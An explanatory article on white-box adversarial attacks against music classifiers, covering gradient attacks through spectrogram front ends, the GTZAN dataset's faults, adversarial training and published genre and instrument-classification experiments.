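# White-box adversarial attacks on end-to-end music information retrieval models

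## How a music model is attacked through its gradients

Music information retrieval (MIR) is the field that builds systems to find music or extract information from it. Streaming services use these systems to recommend songs, including new releases with too few plays for listening histories to help. Tamm and Aljanaki (2026), in *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems*, call this an acute problem for platforms with huge catalogues. Another common use is tagging recordings by genre, mood or instrument so that people can search a large library.

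Most music information retrieval (MIR) systems now use neural networks, which share a weakness first reported in image classifiers. Someone who knows the network can compute a change to a recording that alters the output but is so small that a listener hears little or no difference. The changed recording is called an adversarial example, and the signal added to the original recording x is called the perturbation, written δ. In *End-to-End Adversarial White Box Attacks on Music Instrument Classification*, Prinz and Flexer (2020) saw little security threat in this for music and used attacks mainly to question the validity of MIR systems. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021) then artificially boosted play counts by attacking a real-world music recommender, which made the subject commercially relevant as well.

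### From samples to a label

The instrument classifier that Prinz and Flexer attacked takes a recording as a waveform, a sequence of amplitude samples usually scaled from −1 to 1. Their experiments used 16,000 samples per second, so a four-second accordion recording contains 64,000 numbers. The front end, a chain of signal processing steps with no trainable parameters, processes these numbers before they reach the network.

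The front end begins with a short-time Fourier transform. It cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds), each starting 512 samples after the one before, and measures how strongly each frequency is present in each window. With a(n) for the taper that fades every window in and out, the value for window m and frequency k is

X(m, k) = Σₙ a(n) · x(n + 512m) · e^(−2πikn/2048)

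The squared magnitude |X(m, k)|² is the energy at that frequency and time. These energies form a table called a spectrogram, here with about 125 windows and 1,025 frequencies. Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, so the next step pools the frequencies into 100 bands on the mel scale, which are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. A logarithm then converts energy to decibels, which compresses the gap between loud and quiet, and normalisation puts the bands on a common scale.

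The convolutional network takes in a table of about 12,500 numbers. It slides small learned filters across the table, layer after layer, and outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each of 12 classes, from accordion to xylophone. A softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the largest probability is the answer.

Training also needs a loss L, a single number for how wrong the output is. For a classifier, it is normally the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class y. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower L while the recordings stay fixed. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how L would change if each sample of the recording moved slightly up or down. This is the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, a list of 64,000 slopes, one per sample.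 Backpropagation, the same procedure used in training, computes the whole list in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a single training step on the same recording.

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning full knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the front-end settings. Few people outside a company have that access to its commercial products, but it is still the right place for an evaluator to start. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attack can only put an upper bound on a network's robustness, and that a weak attack, which often fails, gives a bound of little use. An evaluator who runs the attack without gradients may conclude that the model is robust when in fact the search was poor.

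### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Music papers use "end-to-end" in two senses. The older sense describes a model. *Deep Learning Techniques for Music Generation* (2017), a survey, defines the term as learning all features from raw data. In *End-to-end learning for music audio tagging at scale*, Pons, Nieto and colleagues (2017) built a tagger of this kind, a deep stack of very short filters applied directly to the samples, and compared it with a network that takes mel spectrograms. The waveform model did better on all three of their measures when trained on a million songs, but the spectrogram model did better on all three with 500,000. Few researchers have a million labelled songs, which partly explains why the spectrogram became the usual input. Only one of the 45 papers on music recommendation from audio that Tamm and Aljanaki collected used raw waveforms. Recent pretrained music models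 are more mixed. Of those they compare, Jukebox and Music2Vec take raw audio, while MusiCNN and MuQ take spectrograms.

"End-to-end" can also describe an attack, meaning that its gradients pass through the front end to the waveform, whatever the model's architecture. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, the reference case from speech recognition, Carlini and Wagner (2018) differentiated through the whole of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, from the loss back through the network and the fixed spectral front end to the individual samples. Earlier researchers had found it difficult to optimise through that front end. Prinz and Flexer did the same for music by rebuilding their front end in torchaudio, a software library that lets gradients pass through the Fourier transform, the mel bands and the logarithm. Their attack is end-to-end, but their classifier is not end-to-end in the older sense,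 which requires the network to take raw samples as input.

Altering the waveform directly produces audio from the start. An attacker who alters the spectrogram instead may produce one that matches no sound, because overlapping windows share samples and cannot vary independently. From here on, "end-to-end" refers to the attack.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Suppose a model were nothing more than a weighted sum of its input, with score w·x = Σ wᵢxᵢ. An attacker may change each sample by at most ε, the clipping bound, and wants to raise the score as far as possible. The best choice is to push every sample by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

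δ = ε · sign(w), which moves the score by w·δ = ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Every contribution raises the score, so none cancels another. If the n weights have average size m, the score rises by εmn (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). The rise grows with the number of samples, even though no single sample changes by more than ε. In the accordion recording, with 64,000 samples, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the score rises by 0.64.

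Random noise of the same size has almost no effect by comparison. If each sample moves by +ε or −ε at random with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel. The expected shift is zero, and the typical shift is ε·√(Σwᵢ²), or about 0.0025 for the same numbers. The aligned perturbation has the same energy but is √n times as effective, here about 250 times. A model can therefore perform well on audio with added hiss and still fail under a perturbation no louder than that hiss.

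Goodfellow and colleagues showed how large the effect can be in a linear model. They trained a logistic regression, which thresholds a weighted sum, to tell handwritten threes from sevens. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on clean images to 99 per cent when they changed every pixel by a quarter of the brightness range in the worst direction for the model.

Neural networks are not linear, so the argument holds only approximately for them. The gradient takes the place of w, and for small δ the loss at x + δ is roughly L(x) + ∇ₓL·δ. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that idea directly and reported a negative result. An image and its adversarial version lay in different linear pieces of the network's function, and the function bent more often along the adversarial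 direction than along a random one. Carlini and Wagner had found in 2016 that the target class's logit changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results are compatible, since a line with many small bends can still be nearly straight. The sum over samples explains why tiny changes can matter, but it does not predict how large they must be for a given network. Because the linear approximation is accurate only near x, there is good reason to recompute the gradient as the perturbation grows.

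Carlini and Wagner observed in their speech experiments that longer source recordings were easier to steer to a given transcription, but the formula does not imply that this always holds. In a model that averages its evidence over time, each sample's share of the output shrinks as the recording grows, so the gain from having more samples shrinks too.

### Three basic attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the linear argument once:

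δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

Here f is the whole system, including the front end. The attack computes one gradient, keeps only the signs, and moves every sample by ε to increase the loss on the correct label. This form is untargeted, so any wrong output counts as a success. To target a chosen class t, the attacker replaces y with t and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to reduce the loss on t. Carlini and Wagner stress that the method is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation.

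Projected gradient descent repeats the step and looks again at the gradient each time:

δₖ₊₁ = clip( δₖ + η · sign(∇L(f(x + δₖ), y)) )

The step size is η, and "clip" limits every sample of the perturbation to the range from −ε to ε. This attack is also usually untargeted, and the same change of sign lets it aim for a target. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from random points within the allowed range, in case a single start leads to a poor local maximum. On two collections of small images, they restarted it up to 100,000 times per example and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence, though not proof, that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

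Current work on music uses the same method. In *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025) attack models that rate the emotion in a piece. They start from a zero perturbation and run up to 1,000 iterations, with a clipping bound of ε = 0.001 and a step size of η = 0.002. Because the step is twice the bound, each update moves every perturbation value with a non-zero gradient to +ε or −ε. The attack therefore searches over patterns of signs and makes no finer adjustments.

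The third attack drops the idea of spending a fixed budget and looks for a small perturbation that just suffices. Carlini and Wagner's objective is a sum of two terms:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

The first term is the energy of the perturbation (Σδᵢ²). The second measures how far the output still is from the target t, and the constant c sets its weight relative to the first. If c is too small, the perturbation stays small but the output never reaches the target. If c is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than necessary. In their 2016 experiments on handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely worked and attacks with c above 1 always did, but distortion grew with c, so they search for the smallest c that succeeds.

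This attack is targeted by design, though *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a software manual, also gives an untargeted form. Targeted attacks are harder, because an attacker who can reach every class can always produce an untargeted result by choosing the class that needs the smallest perturbation. Success rates for the two kinds are therefore not directly comparable.

The choice of ℓ matters more than one might expect. Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions on images and found a factor of three in distortion between the best and the worst. One of the best compares logits directly:

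ℓ = max( largest logit among the other classes − logit of t, 0 )

This loss drops to zero once t is ahead, so the optimiser stops adding distortion to extend the lead. Cross-entropy has no such stopping point and performed worst in the paper's comparison. In speech, a similar change of loss reduced the average perturbation by 7 decibels, to less than half the amplitude, although the quieter examples worked reliably only against a simpler method of decoding the text. The speech attack could also alter five-second clips of classical music so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as chosen sentences, but this took four times as many iterations and a louder perturbation.

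To attack their instrument classifier, Prinz and Flexer kept the two-part objective, used cross-entropy as ℓ, added a clipping bound and stopped at the first successful perturbation. Given the results on images and speech, a better loss and a longer search would probably find smaller perturbations. The distortion they report may therefore overstate the model's robustness.

The same machinery serves for defence. Adversarial training means training a model on perturbed examples computed against it during training, so that the weights minimise the loss an attacker can maximise:

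min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attack, usually a few steps of projected gradient descent, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Random noise cannot replace the attack in training. Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4 per cent for an ordinary digit classifier under the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9 per cent, but networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still had error rates of 86 to 90 per cent.

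### How large a perturbation is

The clipping bound ε limits the worst single sample. It does not tell how loud the perturbation is next to the music, and for that most music papers report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the recording relative to that of the perturbation, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σxᵢ² / Σδᵢ² ) = 20 · log₁₀( RMS(x) / RMS(δ) )

RMS, the root mean square, is the square root of the average squared sample and measures overall level. A higher SNR means a smaller perturbation.

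If a recording has an RMS level of 0.1 and a perturbation changes every sample by +0.001 or −0.001, the perturbation's RMS level is 0.001. The recording exceeds the perturbation by 100 to 1 in amplitude and 10,000 to 1 in energy, which is an SNR of 40 dB. In a 16-bit file, a change of 0.001 is about 33 of the 32,768 steps between silence and full scale.

The same ε gives a different signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) on different music. On a quiet recording with an RMS level of 0.01, a perturbation of 0.001 at every sample gives an SNR of 20 dB. Hoedt and colleagues report roughly 32 to 37 dB for their perturbed excerpts, which the same perturbation would give on recordings with RMS levels between about 0.04 and 0.07. Readers therefore need both the clipping bound and the level of the recordings to judge how loud the perturbation is relative to the music. SNR predicts audibility poorly, partly because,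 without the clipping bound, it doesn't show whether the energy is spread evenly or concentrated in a few loud moments.

Decibel figures from speech papers need to be converted before any comparison. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 measure compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording and is negative, so −31 dB is a louder perturbation than −38 dB. If the recording with RMS level 0.1 has a peak of 0.5, the perturbation that has an SNR of 40 dB measures −54 dB on their scale.

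## Genre recognition: changing the spectrogram and turning it back into sound

The first published white-box attack on music models targeted genre recognition. In *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015) took a method that had fooled image classifiers and adapted it to networks that read spectrograms. They wanted to know whether high scores on genre benchmarks showed that a network had learned anything about genre. Sturm already doubted this, having reviewed some 500 works from a decade of genre recognition research and concluded in *The State of the Art Ten Years After* that most evaluation in the field lacked validity.

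The 2015 networks had a simpler front end than the instrument classifier in the previous section. This front end applied a Fourier transform to windows of 1,024 samples (46 milliseconds) that started 512 samples apart. For each window, the transform gave the magnitude (strength) and phase (position in its cycle) of 513 frequencies. The front end kept the magnitudes, discarded the phases and did not use mel bands or a logarithm.

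Kereliuk and colleagues compared a fully connected network, in which every unit receives all outputs of the previous layer, with a convolutional network. The fully connected network took in one window at a time, while the convolutional network took in 100 windows together, about 2.35 seconds of music. Both produced probabilities for ten genres, and the genre with the highest average probability over the whole recording became the label.

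### The faults of GTZAN

The researchers used two music collections. GTZAN, which is public, has 100 thirty-second excerpts in each of ten genres, including blues and rock. The Latin Music Database, which is private, has 3,229 full-length recordings in ten categories, and the researchers used the first 30 seconds of each recording.

GTZAN is the most-used public dataset in genre recognition, but it has serious faults. Sturm (2013) catalogued repeated recordings, wrong labels and distorted files in *The GTZAN dataset*. At least 100 published works had used the dataset, and Sturm found few signs that their authors knew of these faults. Many labels are also open to dispute. *Machine learning for music genre* (2019) cites a comparison in which musical experts agreed with GTZAN's labels only 59.1 per cent of the time on average.

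Repeated artists cause a less obvious problem. The 100 pop excerpts in GTZAN come from four artists, 25 from each. A random split puts some of an artist's songs in the training set and others in the test set, so a network can score well by recognising the artist's voice or production style. Many artists work in a single genre, as *Texture Selection for Automatic Music Genre Classification* (2019) points out, so the artist is a reliable clue to the label.

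To measure the effect, Kereliuk and colleagues split GTZAN in two ways. One split was random, with 500 excerpts for training, 250 for validation and 250 for testing. For the other, they removed 70 duplicate or distorted files and divided the rest by hand so that no artist appeared in more than one part. The fully connected network supplied features to a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. The best system on the random split scored 81.2 per cent there and 49.0 per cent on the cleaned split. All sixteen versions lost between 28 and 37 percentage points. Because the researchers removed the faulty files and separated the artists at the same time, the result does not show how much each change contributed to the drop.

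On the cleaned split, a simple classifier with hand-designed features did better than all but one of the sixteen. Its features were 13 numbers describing the shape of the spectrum and a count of how often the waveform crosses zero. It was also trained on the validation excerpts, which may account for part of its lead. On the Latin recordings, it did much worse than the networks.

*MARBLE* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) still uses the cleaned split in its benchmark of pretrained music models, and the specialised models listed in *YuE* (2025) score between 78.6 and 86.6 per cent on that benchmark's GTZAN task. Other work still uses splits that ignore artists. *ResMamba* (Zhang and Qu, 2026) reports 89.0 per cent on GTZAN with such a split. It also cites 82.4 per cent from another group that separated artists and removed near-duplicates, and notes that the two figures are not directly comparable.

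### Why most altered spectrograms match no sound

Most altered spectrograms don't correspond to any sound, because overlapping windows share samples. For example, an attacker might set one column to zero and leave its neighbours alone. For that column to be zero, practically all of the window's 1,024 samples must be zero. Those samples make up half of each neighbouring window, so the neighbouring columns would have to change too.

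Each new window covers 512 new samples of the recording, but its Fourier transform contains 1,024 independent numbers, half of which repeat information from neighboring windows. With phases included, the spectrogram therefore holds about twice as many numbers as the recording, so they cannot all vary freely. A spectrogram is valid, or consistent, if it is the short-time Fourier transform of some real signal. *GLA-Grad* (2024) gives a formal definition.

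The usual remedy is the Griffin–Lim algorithm, published in 1984, which searches for a waveform whose magnitudes come close to a given table. As *GLA-Grad++* (2025) describes it, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It combines the desired magnitudes with its current estimate of the phases to form a complex table C. It then converts C to a waveform and transforms that waveform again:

P(C) = STFT( inverse STFT( C ) )

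The inverse short-time Fourier transform (STFT) blends the overlapping windows into one signal. The new table is the STFT of that signal, so it is valid, though its magnitudes may differ from the desired ones. The algorithm keeps the new phases, restores the desired magnitudes and repeats.

Normally the phases are unknown, so the algorithm starts from random ones and can settle on a poor solution. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) shows that the algorithm often fails to recover a signal even from its true magnitudes. An attacker, however, has the original recording, whose phases are nearly right for a slightly altered version. Kereliuk and colleagues kept these phases and found that a single pass was enough.

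### The attack step by step

The attack is targeted. It starts from the magnitudes X of the original recording and searches for nearby magnitudes to which the network gives a chosen genre y with a required confidence. Each round begins with a gradient step from the current table Xₖ:

V = Xₖ − μ · ∇L(Xₖ, y)

L is the cross-entropy for the target genre and μ is the step size, so the step raises the probability of y. The paper's listing has a plus sign, but its text describes gradient descent. The step uses the gradient's values, not just their signs.

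Magnitudes can't be negative, so the attack sets any negative entries of V to zero. It then attaches the original phases, converts the table to a waveform and computes that waveform's magnitudes, which form a valid table, W.

The round ends by pulling W back towards X if it has moved too far. Let d be the distance between W and X, the square root of the summed squared differences, and let d_max be the largest distance allowed:

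ν = max( 0, d / d_max − 1 )

Xₖ₊₁ = ( W + νX ) / ( 1 + ν )

If W lies within the limit, ν is zero and W stays as it is. If W lies twice as far from X as allowed, ν is 1 and the new table is the average of W and X, which lies exactly at the limit. The attacker sets d_max through the SNR. At 15 dB, the change can be at most 18 per cent of the size of the original.

This pull-back can undo a little of the projection, because the average of two valid tables of magnitudes may not be valid. The limit also covers differences in magnitude but not in phase, so the waveform may change by more than the limit suggests.

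The attack stops when the average probability of y reaches the required confidence or when it hits the limit on rounds, usually 100. It needs a projection because the gradients stop at the spectrogram. Prinz and Flexer later avoided this step by attacking the waveform directly.

### How far accuracy fell

In one experiment, the researchers drew a target genre at random for every test recording, required 90 per cent confidence and set the limit at 15 dB. One target in ten is the correct genre by chance, so a perfect attack would leave accuracy at about 10 per cent. On the cleaned GTZAN split, the attack reduced the system's accuracy from 49 per cent to chance level, with an average SNR of 23 dB. The random forest made that system's final decision, but the attack used only the gradients of the network that supplied its features. Under the same settings, the score of the convolutional network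 for Latin music fell less, from 0.63 to 0.41.

Another test compared the two kinds of network on the Latin recordings, with artists separated. The attack always targeted a wrong genre and had to reach only 50 per cent confidence. The researchers set the limit to −300 dB, which in practice allows a change of any size. They ran the same test on adversarially trained networks.

| Network | Accuracy on original recordings | Accuracy under attack | Average SNR |
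|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Fully connected, adversarially trained | 0.55 | 0.06 | 36.5 dB |
| Convolutional | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |
| Convolutional, adversarially trained | 0.56 | 0.21 | 9.7 dB |

The fully connected network failed almost completely when the perturbations' amplitude was about 1.3 per cent of the music's. For the convolutional network, successful perturbations averaged about a third of the music's amplitude. Kereliuk and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks are more robust to this attack, but could not yet explain why.

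The remaining accuracy of 0.21 is weak evidence of robustness. The attack had no limit on how much it could change a recording, so it could in principle have replaced the recording with one from another genre. A change that causes a wrong answer must therefore exist for practically every recording, and the attack failed where its search didn't find one. A better search might also find smaller perturbations, which would narrow the gap between the two networks.

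The researchers also took ten pieces, by artists from Rossini to the Rolling Stones, and tried to make the GTZAN network give each piece all ten genre labels. They succeeded in every case but one. The average SNR was 34.5 dB when they required 50 per cent confidence and 26.8 dB when they required 90 per cent, so the perturbations at 90 per cent had about 2.4 times the amplitude.

They listened to these examples and found the changes very minor but "certainly perceptible", unlike those reported for images. Pitch, rhythm, lyrics and instruments stayed the same. This was their own judgement of perturbations around 27 to 35 dB, and it does not apply to the much louder ones that the convolutional network required.

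Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen had reported in *Deep Learning, Audio Adversaries, and Music Content Analysis* (2015), a shorter conference paper, that simple filtering of the input did not neutralise their attack. Filtering is a plausible defence to try because the spectra differed most at high frequencies.

### Why adversarial training did not help

Training a network took 50 to 200 passes through the data, so running the full attack on every recording in every pass would have been too slow. Kereliuk and colleagues instead took a single gradient step from each training example towards a randomly chosen genre, and trained the network to label the altered version with its correct genre. Training did not include the projection, so most of the altered spectrograms the network learned from did not correspond to any sound. The attack used in testing did include it.

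The defence barely worked. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.03 to 0.06 for the fully connected network and stayed at 0.21 for the convolutional one. Because the test put no limit on the perturbation, the size needed to cause an error is more informative than accuracy, but it hardly changed either. Accuracy on the original recordings fell by 0.08 and 0.07 respectively.

The researchers suggested that, because the input has so many dimensions, adversarial examples might be packed too densely for training on a small number of them to protect against new ones. Results on images count against dimension as the whole explanation. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on multi-step attacks, and it kept 46 per cent accuracy under strong attacks on small colour photographs. Each photograph contains 3,072 numbers, six times as many as the fully connected music network takes in. Those attacks had a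 fixed size limit, though, so the comparison is imperfect. In music, adversarial training did help Hoedt and colleagues' emotion models in 2025.

Another possible cause is that the one-step examples were too weak. Kereliuk and colleagues noticed that a single step often confused the network, but seldom with high confidence. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) later showed how training on one-step examples can fail. A network can lower its training loss without becoming robust if it develops sharp curvature near the training examples, so that a single gradient step no longer leads to a harmful input. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the network appears robust because its gradients are uninformative, although harmful inputs still exist nearby.

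Tramèr and colleagues found this pattern in a large image classifier after one-step training. One-step perturbations computed on the classifier itself caused errors on 26.6 per cent of images, while perturbations computed on a different, undefended network caused errors on 36.3 per cent.

One-step training does not always fail, however. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty fast training methods on images under identical conditions. Against a strong combination of attacks on the same kind of small photographs, plain one-step training kept 37 per cent accuracy. The best one-step variant kept 50 per cent, about the same as the best multi-step training, and took less than half as long to train. Weak examples may therefore account for much of the disappointing result in 2015, but the missing projection and the unlimited test could also have contributed. Kereliuk and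 colleagues report results only for the full attack. Testing the trained networks with the one-step attack as well would have helped to separate these causes. If the networks had resisted it but still failed under the full attack, gradient masking would be the likely explanation.

More recent work on audio shows that multi-step adversarial training can protect a network that takes spectrograms as input, at least against a restricted attack. In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues used an attack that makes each mel band louder or quieter by a factor that stays constant over time, as a different microphone might. Training against this attack improved accuracy on attacked inputs for three datasets, including one of musical instrument sounds, but took up to ten times as long. The filters have only 128 adjustable values, so the result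 does not test whether high dimension was the obstacle in 2015.

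## Instrument classification: four attacks computed on the waveform

The first white-box attacks on music models to be computed directly on the waveform targeted an instrument classifier. Prinz, Flexer and Widmer (2021), in *On End-to-End White-Box Adversarial Attacks in Music Information Retrieval*, compared four of these attacks and then used one against a music recommender. The instrument experiments first appeared in a 2020 preprint by Prinz and Flexer, which gives the same main results and some details that the journal article leaves out.

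Single instruments are a demanding test for an attacker because a faint hiss that a full band would cover can be heard as a glockenspiel note fades into silence. Instrument labels are also much less open to dispute than genre labels, since listeners can agree on whether a recording contains an accordion.

### A small classifier of single sounds

The recordings came from a 2019 audio tagging challenge, whose curated training set has 4,970 clips of many kinds of sound. Prinz and colleagues kept the 799 clips that carried exactly one of 12 musical labels, two of which are male and female singing. Each label has between 47 and 75 clips. The clips last from 0.3 to 29.3 seconds, with a median of 3.3 seconds, and most contain isolated notes or one instrument playing alone.

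The last step of the convolutional network averages each class's evidence over frequency and then takes the maximum over time, so the score for "accordion" depends on the moment that looks most like an accordion. This probably helps an attacker more than averaging over time would, because one convincing moment is enough if no other class scores higher at any point in the clip.

Prinz and colleagues trained the network on 599 clips and used the other 200 for both tuning and the attacks. The network labelled 167 of those 200 correctly, an accuracy of 0.835. Always choosing "gong", the most frequent label, would give an accuracy of 0.125. Tuning on the same clips may have inflated the network's accuracy, so the researchers repeated the experiments with a separate test set and found very similar results.

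### A distance measured at several window lengths

Two of the four attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, were untargeted. The third was Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack. The fourth keeps its structure but replaces the energy of the perturbation with a distance between spectrograms:

D(x, x + δ) = Σᵢ ( ‖Xᵢ − X̂ᵢ‖₁ + ‖log Xᵢ − log X̂ᵢ‖₁ )

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · ℓ(x + δ, t)

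Xᵢ and X̂ᵢ are the spectrograms of the original and perturbed recordings at the i-th window length. The bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences over all entries. The six window lengths range from 2,048 samples down to 64, and neighbouring windows overlap by 75 per cent. Prinz and colleagues took this multi-scale loss from work by Engel and colleagues (2020) on differentiable signal processing.

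The different window lengths matter because no single spectrogram is precise in both time and frequency. At 16,000 samples per second, the longest window lasts 128 milliseconds and measures frequencies about 8 Hz apart, but it smears a drum hit across its whole length. The shortest lasts 4 milliseconds and places the hit precisely, but its frequencies are 250 Hz apart. A perturbation may barely change one spectrogram but greatly change another, and the sum penalises changes in either.

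The logarithmic term strongly discourages the attack from adding sound where a recording is almost silent. Suppose a perturbation raises one entry from 1 to 1.1 and another from 0.001 to 0.101. The first term is 0.1 for both changes. With natural logarithms, the second term is 0.095 for the loud entry and 4.6 for the quiet one. The energy penalty in the third attack treats loud and quiet entries the same.

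The multi-scale loss still only roughly approximates human hearing. It does not include hearing thresholds or model masking, in which a loud sound hides a quieter one nearby. It also slows each iteration, because the attack must compute six additional spectrograms.

### Results under two selection rules

The researchers tried many parameter settings for each attack. From those that succeeded on at least 150 of the 200 clips, they chose the one with the highest average SNR, then repeated the selection with a minimum of 180 clips. The iterative attacks ran for up to 500 iterations per clip. For the targeted attacks, each clip was assigned a random target other than the network's original prediction. For attacks that involved randomness, the figures below are averages over five runs.

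| Attack | Required successes | Successes | Accuracy after attack | Average SNR | Median iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 150 | 153 | 0.250 | −7.7 dB | 1 |
| Projected gradient descent | 150 | 151.8 | 0.171 | 40.1 dB | 15.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 150 | 153.2 | 0.201 | 44.2 dB | 51.4 |
| Carlini–Wagner, multi-scale | 150 | 163.6 | 0.167 | 43.8 dB | 71.6 |
| Fast gradient sign | 180 | 179 | 0.130 | −24.8 dB | 1 |
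| Projected gradient descent | 180 | 190.8 | 0.026 | 16.5 dB | 2.0 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 180 | 180.2 | 0.094 | 43.0 dB | 66.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner, multi-scale | 180 | 196.4 | 0.024 | 39.5 dB | 22.6 |

The fast gradient sign method never reached 180 successes, so the table gives its highest count.

Under the looser rule, both targeted attacks succeeded on more than three quarters of the clips, with perturbations at about 0.6 per cent of the music's amplitude. Prinz and colleagues describe perturbations at an SNR of around 40 dB as usually inaudible or audible as faint high-frequency noise. They base this on listening examples and report no formal listening test. The average SNR and iteration count cover successful attacks only.

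The accuracy depends on more than the number of successful attacks. The network had mislabelled 33 clips before any attack, and a random target would be the correct label for about three of them. A successful attack on one of those three raises the accuracy.

The energy of the perturbation does not explain its effect. When the researchers added white noise as a control, at an average SNR of 42.7 dB, accuracy fell only to 0.785 in all five repetitions. This was a net loss of 10 correct answers, compared with about 127 for the Carlini–Wagner attack at a slightly higher SNR. Still, it is also a weakness that the classifier's accuracy fell by five percentage points with noise that most people would hardly notice.

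The researchers also tried to make the network classify every clip as accordion, which was one of the hardest targets in the earlier runs and the label with the fewest clips. The network already classified 12 of the 200 clips that way. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on 184 of the other 188, and the multi-scale version on 181. The four clips on which the first attack failed were of gongs and male singing. The average SNR was about 37.5 dB for both attacks, with a standard deviation of nearly 11 dB across clips. Many of the perturbations were therefore much louder than the average suggests. At one standard deviation below the average, about 27 dB, the perturbation has 4.5 per cent of the recording's amplitude.

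### Why a single step needed audible noise

The perturbation has about 2.4 times the amplitude of the recording at −7.7 dB and about 17 times at −24.8 dB. Prinz and colleagues could still recognise the instruments at −7.7 dB, but found the audio at −24.8 dB too distorted to be meaningful. Few attacks with smaller steps succeeded.

The logarithm in the front end offers a likely explanation. Let X be the value of the Fourier transform at one time and frequency, and let D be what the perturbation adds there. The log energy changes by

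log|X + D|² − log|X|² ≈ 2 · Re(D / X)

This approximation holds only while D is much smaller than X. The slope is steepest where the recording is quietest, so the gradient heavily weights near-silent regions, where the approximation fails first. If X is 0.001 and D is 0.01, it predicts a rise of 20, while the true rise is 4.8. Pooling into mel bands reduces this effect but does not remove it. A single large step therefore relies on slopes that no longer apply at its endpoint, while an iterative attack takes small steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

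The comparison also puts the one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, at a disadvantage because it used the same step size for all 200 clips. That step had to be large enough to change the label of the 150th easiest clip, whereas an iterative attack can stop early on an easy clip and leave it with a small perturbation. Choosing the smallest sufficient step for each clip would have raised the method's average SNR by an unknown amount.

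At these levels, it is unclear whether the label changes depended on the gradient. The researchers ran the white-noise control only at about 43 dB, and random noise with more than twice the amplitude of the music might also change most labels. In the preprint, Prinz and Flexer note that when they allowed larger perturbations, the two untargeted attacks made the network label more and more clips as gongs, harmonicas or hi-hats. A hi-hat sounds much like a burst of noise, so the network may have been reasonably labelling the loudest sound in the clip.

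### How step size and stopping shaped the ranking

Prinz and colleagues rank the Carlini–Wagner attack first for average SNR and observe that both targeted attacks found quieter perturbations than the untargeted ones. Untargeted attacks cannot inherently need louder perturbations, however, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed 180 labels at an average SNR of 43 dB, so equally quiet untargeted perturbations exist for those clips. Projected gradient descent did not find them at the settings that gave 16.5 dB, where the perturbation has about 15 per cent of the recording's amplitude.

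Those settings explain most of the gap. The attack stopped as soon as the label changed, which took a median of two steps out of a possible 500. So few steps are enough only if each one is large, and the procedure didn't include a later search for a quieter perturbation.

Projected gradient descent also had a lower SNR because it started from random noise spread evenly between −ε and ε, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attacks started from a zero perturbation. This noise has an RMS level of ε/√3, only 4.8 dB below the loudest perturbation that the clipping bound allows. The bound therefore almost completely determined the loudness before the search began, and stopping early reduced it little. With a smaller bound and smaller steps, the same attack reached an SNR of 40.1 dB on about 152 clips. The chosen setting exceeded the required 180 successes by almost 11, so settings between these two might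 have passed 180 at an SNR much higher than 16.5 dB.

The comparison between the two Carlini–Wagner attacks is just as uncertain. Under the stricter rule, the multi-scale version's SNR is 3.5 dB lower, but it also succeeded on 16 more clips, which were probably among the hardest. SNR also favours the standard version, because that version minimises the energy of the perturbation, which is what SNR measures. The multi-scale version minimises a different quantity and is meant to sound better, but only a listening test could show whether it does.

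An average SNR means little without the number of successful attacks it was computed from. In their parameter search, Prinz and Flexer report a highest average SNR of 64.3 dB for the multi-scale attack, but the setting that produced it succeeded on three clips. The highest average for the standard version was 46.9 dB, with 52 successes.

Stopping at the first success also produces adversarial examples that the network classifies with low confidence. Its average confidence was 0.93 on the original clips, but between 0.44 and 0.55 on the adversarial examples from the three iterative attacks under the looser rule. This complicates the comparison with the genre attack by Kereliuk and colleagues, who set a required confidence in advance. Prinz and Flexer reached slightly higher SNRs, but at lower confidence and on a different task.

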